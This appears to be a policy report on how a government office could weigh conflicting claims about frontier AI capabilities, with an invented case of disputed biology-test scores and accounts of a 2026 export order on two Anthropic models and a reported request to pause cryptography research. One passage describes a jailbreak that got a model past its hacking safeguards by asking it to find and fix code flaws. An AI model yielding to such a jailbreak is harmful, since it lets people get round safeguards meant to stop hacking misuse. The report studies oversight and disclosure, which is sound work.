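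The United States has parts of both designs but no public office that does the whole job. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that a CISA official did not know when the centre would be ready. IAPS welcomed the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409 but said important questions remained about how it would work.

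The NSA may already do some of a coordinator's work in secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The agency has not published a procedure for weighing a developer's account against anyone else's.

### Three accounts of one model

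Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks. It reports that the model scored 52% on a test of biological laboratory skills. The developer's published framework requires stronger safeguards at 60%. A contractor that tested the model sends the coordinator a score of 67%. An employee then reports through a confidential channel that the developer tested an earlier version.

The test has 200 questions about why experiments on harmless organisms failed. Diagnosing failed experiments would also be useful to someone making a weapon, but the coordinator can compare the scores without handling instructions for making anything dangerous.

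The coordinator first records who made each claim, when, how they know, and which model version and settings it concerns. The developer reports that the model had one attempt at each question and no software tools, but does not name a version. The contractor tested the version intended for release and gave it tools and five attempts. The employee helped train the model and saw in a log that the company's test ran in March, before the last round of training, but has not seen the results.

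Next, the coordinator checks whether any of the reports share a source. The employee raised the problem in an internal message on 20 May, five days before the contractor started work, so the employee is not repeating the contractor's finding. The two scores are less independent because the contractor used the developer's questions, so if those questions are poor, both scores will be misleading.

### Grading the source and the claim

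The coordinator then grades each source and its information separately. Intelligence services do this with the Admiralty code, which NATO forces still use. A letter rates the source's record, and a number rates how well the information fits with what else is known.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
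| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An F or a 6 means that the official does not know, which is different from a bad grade. The employee gets an F because they have never contacted the office before. But their claim is specific and would help explain why the two scores differ, so the coordinator grades it F2. The developer's earlier reports have held up, but two sources now cast doubt on this one, so it gets a B4. The contractor's score gets a B3 until someone checks the contractor's methods.

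If the coordinator used a single grade for trustworthiness, the employee's tip might get the lowest priority because nobody knew the employee. Analysts made the opposite mistake on Iraq when they treated Curveball's untested story as if both the source and the information were good, which helped mislead the United States.

The code has weaknesses too. Two officials may understand "probably true" differently, and people tend to give a source and its claim matching grades, so a respected source's claim gets a good number without any check. The coordinator should therefore add a sentence explaining each grade. It should also grade a source's reliability on the specific subject, since a contractor may be reliable about test scores but know little about how the company trained the model.

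### Finding the cause

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two tests were equivalent, a difference of 15 percentage points on 200 questions would appear in fewer than one comparison in 400. The coordinator lists three better explanations: the model may have improved after March, the contractor's tools and extra attempts may have helped it, or the contractor may have marked the answers too generously.

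To choose a test, the coordinator writes down what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole gap.

| Explanation | Contractor repeats its test | Developer's method on the new version | Outsider re-marks the contractor's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Tools and attempts helped | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| The marking was generous | 67% | 52% | 52% |

Running the developer's method on the new version distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, and re-marking the answers distinguishes those two from each other. Having the contractor repeat its work would not help identify the cause, because all three explanations predict the same score.

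The coordinator can check the employee's claim even more quickly by asking the developer for the digital fingerprint of the model file behind every result in the report. Asking about every result helps hide which one the employee mentioned, and the contractor's score gives the coordinator an obvious reason to ask.

It also sets a deadline of ten working days, which leaves two weeks before the release. If the tests are not finished by the deadline, the coordinator will act on the higher score. If the coordinator accepted the lower score instead, the developer could benefit from delaying the tests, since it controls access to the model.

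Suppose the fingerprint shows that the developer tested the March version. When government testers repeat that test, the March version scores 51%, so the developer did not invent its result. The new version scores 61% with the same method. A government biologist regrades 40 of the 134 answers that the contractor counted as correct and rejects one, which suggests the contractor's score should be about 65%.

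The later training therefore explains roughly nine points of the original gap. Tools and extra attempts explain most of the rest, and generous marking explains a little. All three accounts were partly right. The developer had reported a real result for the wrong version of the model.

A score of 65% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, so the coordinator cannot be certain that the model is above the threshold. It still treats the model as above the threshold, because both tests of the new version gave scores over 60% and a determined user would have tools and more than one attempt. The developer's framework then requires stronger safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, so the finding matters even if the coordinator cannot block a release.

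The coordinator records each remaining question with a date and the name of whoever should answer it. The coordinator does not know whether the company filed the March result by mistake. The Attorney General may want to ask, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can break the law. A score on written questions also does not show whether an amateur would succeed in a real laboratory. Health officials could commission a study using harmless organisms, but it would take months. The coordinator also notes in the file that it will reopen the case if the developer trains the model further.

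The coordinator tells the health department the scores, the version, the safeguards and the open questions, but leaves out the employee's identity and the test answers. A company that makes DNA to order might receive only a request to screen its customers more strictly. Intelligence agencies use a similar method, the "tear line", to separate what a wider group may read from what must stay secret.

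### Why a developer might report less

A developer that expects this much attention may decide to say less. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that voluntary information-sharing with the government already faced hurdles and would probably not be enough as transparency became more costly. A legal duty to report helps, but a company can still meet it by writing vaguely or testing less.

Leaks are one risk. Companies worry that an agency will lose their secrets, and some intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, fear that China could steal the AI laboratories' work on encryption. The coordinator can reduce the risk by collecting less. The 2024 design would exclude a model's architecture, training data and training methods from reports, and the coordinator in the invented case needed none of them. US freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public.

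Checking also takes up staff time. In the invented case, the developer had to find an old model file, give testers access to two versions and answer questions in the last month before a release. Developers also have to send different reports to several states and the European Union. A coordinator could save them work if those authorities accepted the same form, but the authorities would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

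Fear of penalties is harder to deal with, partly because a company can get into trouble for sharing an accurate result. Hersman notes that some findings about weapons fall under export controls, so a company that shares them may face fines or prosecution and find it safer to keep quiet. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that even giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. A biological or hacking test could therefore break the law if it revealed controlled information to a foreign employee. A coordinator should tell a contractor which staff may take part before asking it to repeat a sensitive test.

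### The export-licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models away from their users. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of those safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled to discuss something else.

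The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive refused to act and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. Both accounts could be accurate if long talks ended in an ultimatum, but they leave unclear how much Anthropic knew about the problem it was supposed to fix.

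The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the evidence was weak. The company understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

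A coordinator could have tested that claim quickly by giving GPT-5.5 the same code. If GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws, the demonstration would have been a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, though the same jailbreak might still have allowed a more dangerous use. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts still unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

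CAISI and the NSA later judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and the company made further changes. This suggests the government's testers saw a real problem, although a cautious agency might also ask for more than the danger required. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic's customers had been without the models for 18 days.

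The order resulted from a disclosure by Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak on their own, so Anthropic would not have avoided the order by being less candid. But Anthropic's earlier warnings about its models' hacking abilities may have made officials quicker to act, and other developers could conclude that such warnings are risky.

The episode could also discourage outside testers. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now knows that mentioning it to an official could get the model shut down worldwide. As Just Security points out, the government settled the matter only for these two models and could take the same action against any laboratory's next one. With a published procedure, testers would at least know what would happen to their reports.

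### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Developers' disclosures reportedly led directly to a second government intervention. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

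In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of this account. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some existing encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic (2026)). They said they had since restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. They did not mention a pause, but they cited a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they had some reason to discuss the idea.

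*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so another office could have made it. Alternatively, the NSA could have asked for something that it would not call a pause. The request's wording, date and sender would settle most of the dispute, but more news stories relying on the same few officials would not.

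It is also hard to tell whether the request has made companies less willing to report. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are still working closely with the government, and VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed the NSA's public warning about encryption. But these companies came forward, and if another laboratory found a similar weakness and kept it quiet, no one's account would mention it.

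### Legal protection and limits on use

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a hostile server, in the ways the law allows. It also lets companies exchange this information without breaking antitrust law and bars agencies from using it to punish a company for lawful activities. The 2024 design would give reports on dual-use capabilities similar protection.

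The existing law would not cover the biological test in the invented case, because a score on laboratory questions is not a sign of a cyberattack. The law may also lapse soon, since a stopgap keeps its liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech.

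The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council in which companies and officials discuss threats to critical infrastructure, but without the liability protections its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An executive who could once describe an incident to the group in confidence may now want to consult a lawyer first.

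Hersman proposes a stricter limit, which would bar the government from basing punitive regulation or law enforcement on information shared with the fusion centre. This would encourage companies to be frank about how people misuse their models, but if it also covered mandatory disclosures, it could protect a company that lied in them. If the coordinator in the invented case had found that managers hid the new version's score, such a limit would have stopped the coordinator from telling the Attorney General.

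Aviation has found a compromise. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain as it approached Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The system has received more than two million reports.

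Pilots who report also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that discovers it has reported the wrong version and corrects the mistake within ten days, but not one that knew the score was wrong when it filed the report. CAISI could receive the corrections, as NASA receives reports from pilots, because it tests models but does not regulate the companies that make them.

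Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an unusual capability might be enough to identify the developer. The coordinator would have to rely more on legal limits on what agencies can do with a report, and companies would have to trust the government to keep to those limits even when a model alarmed it.
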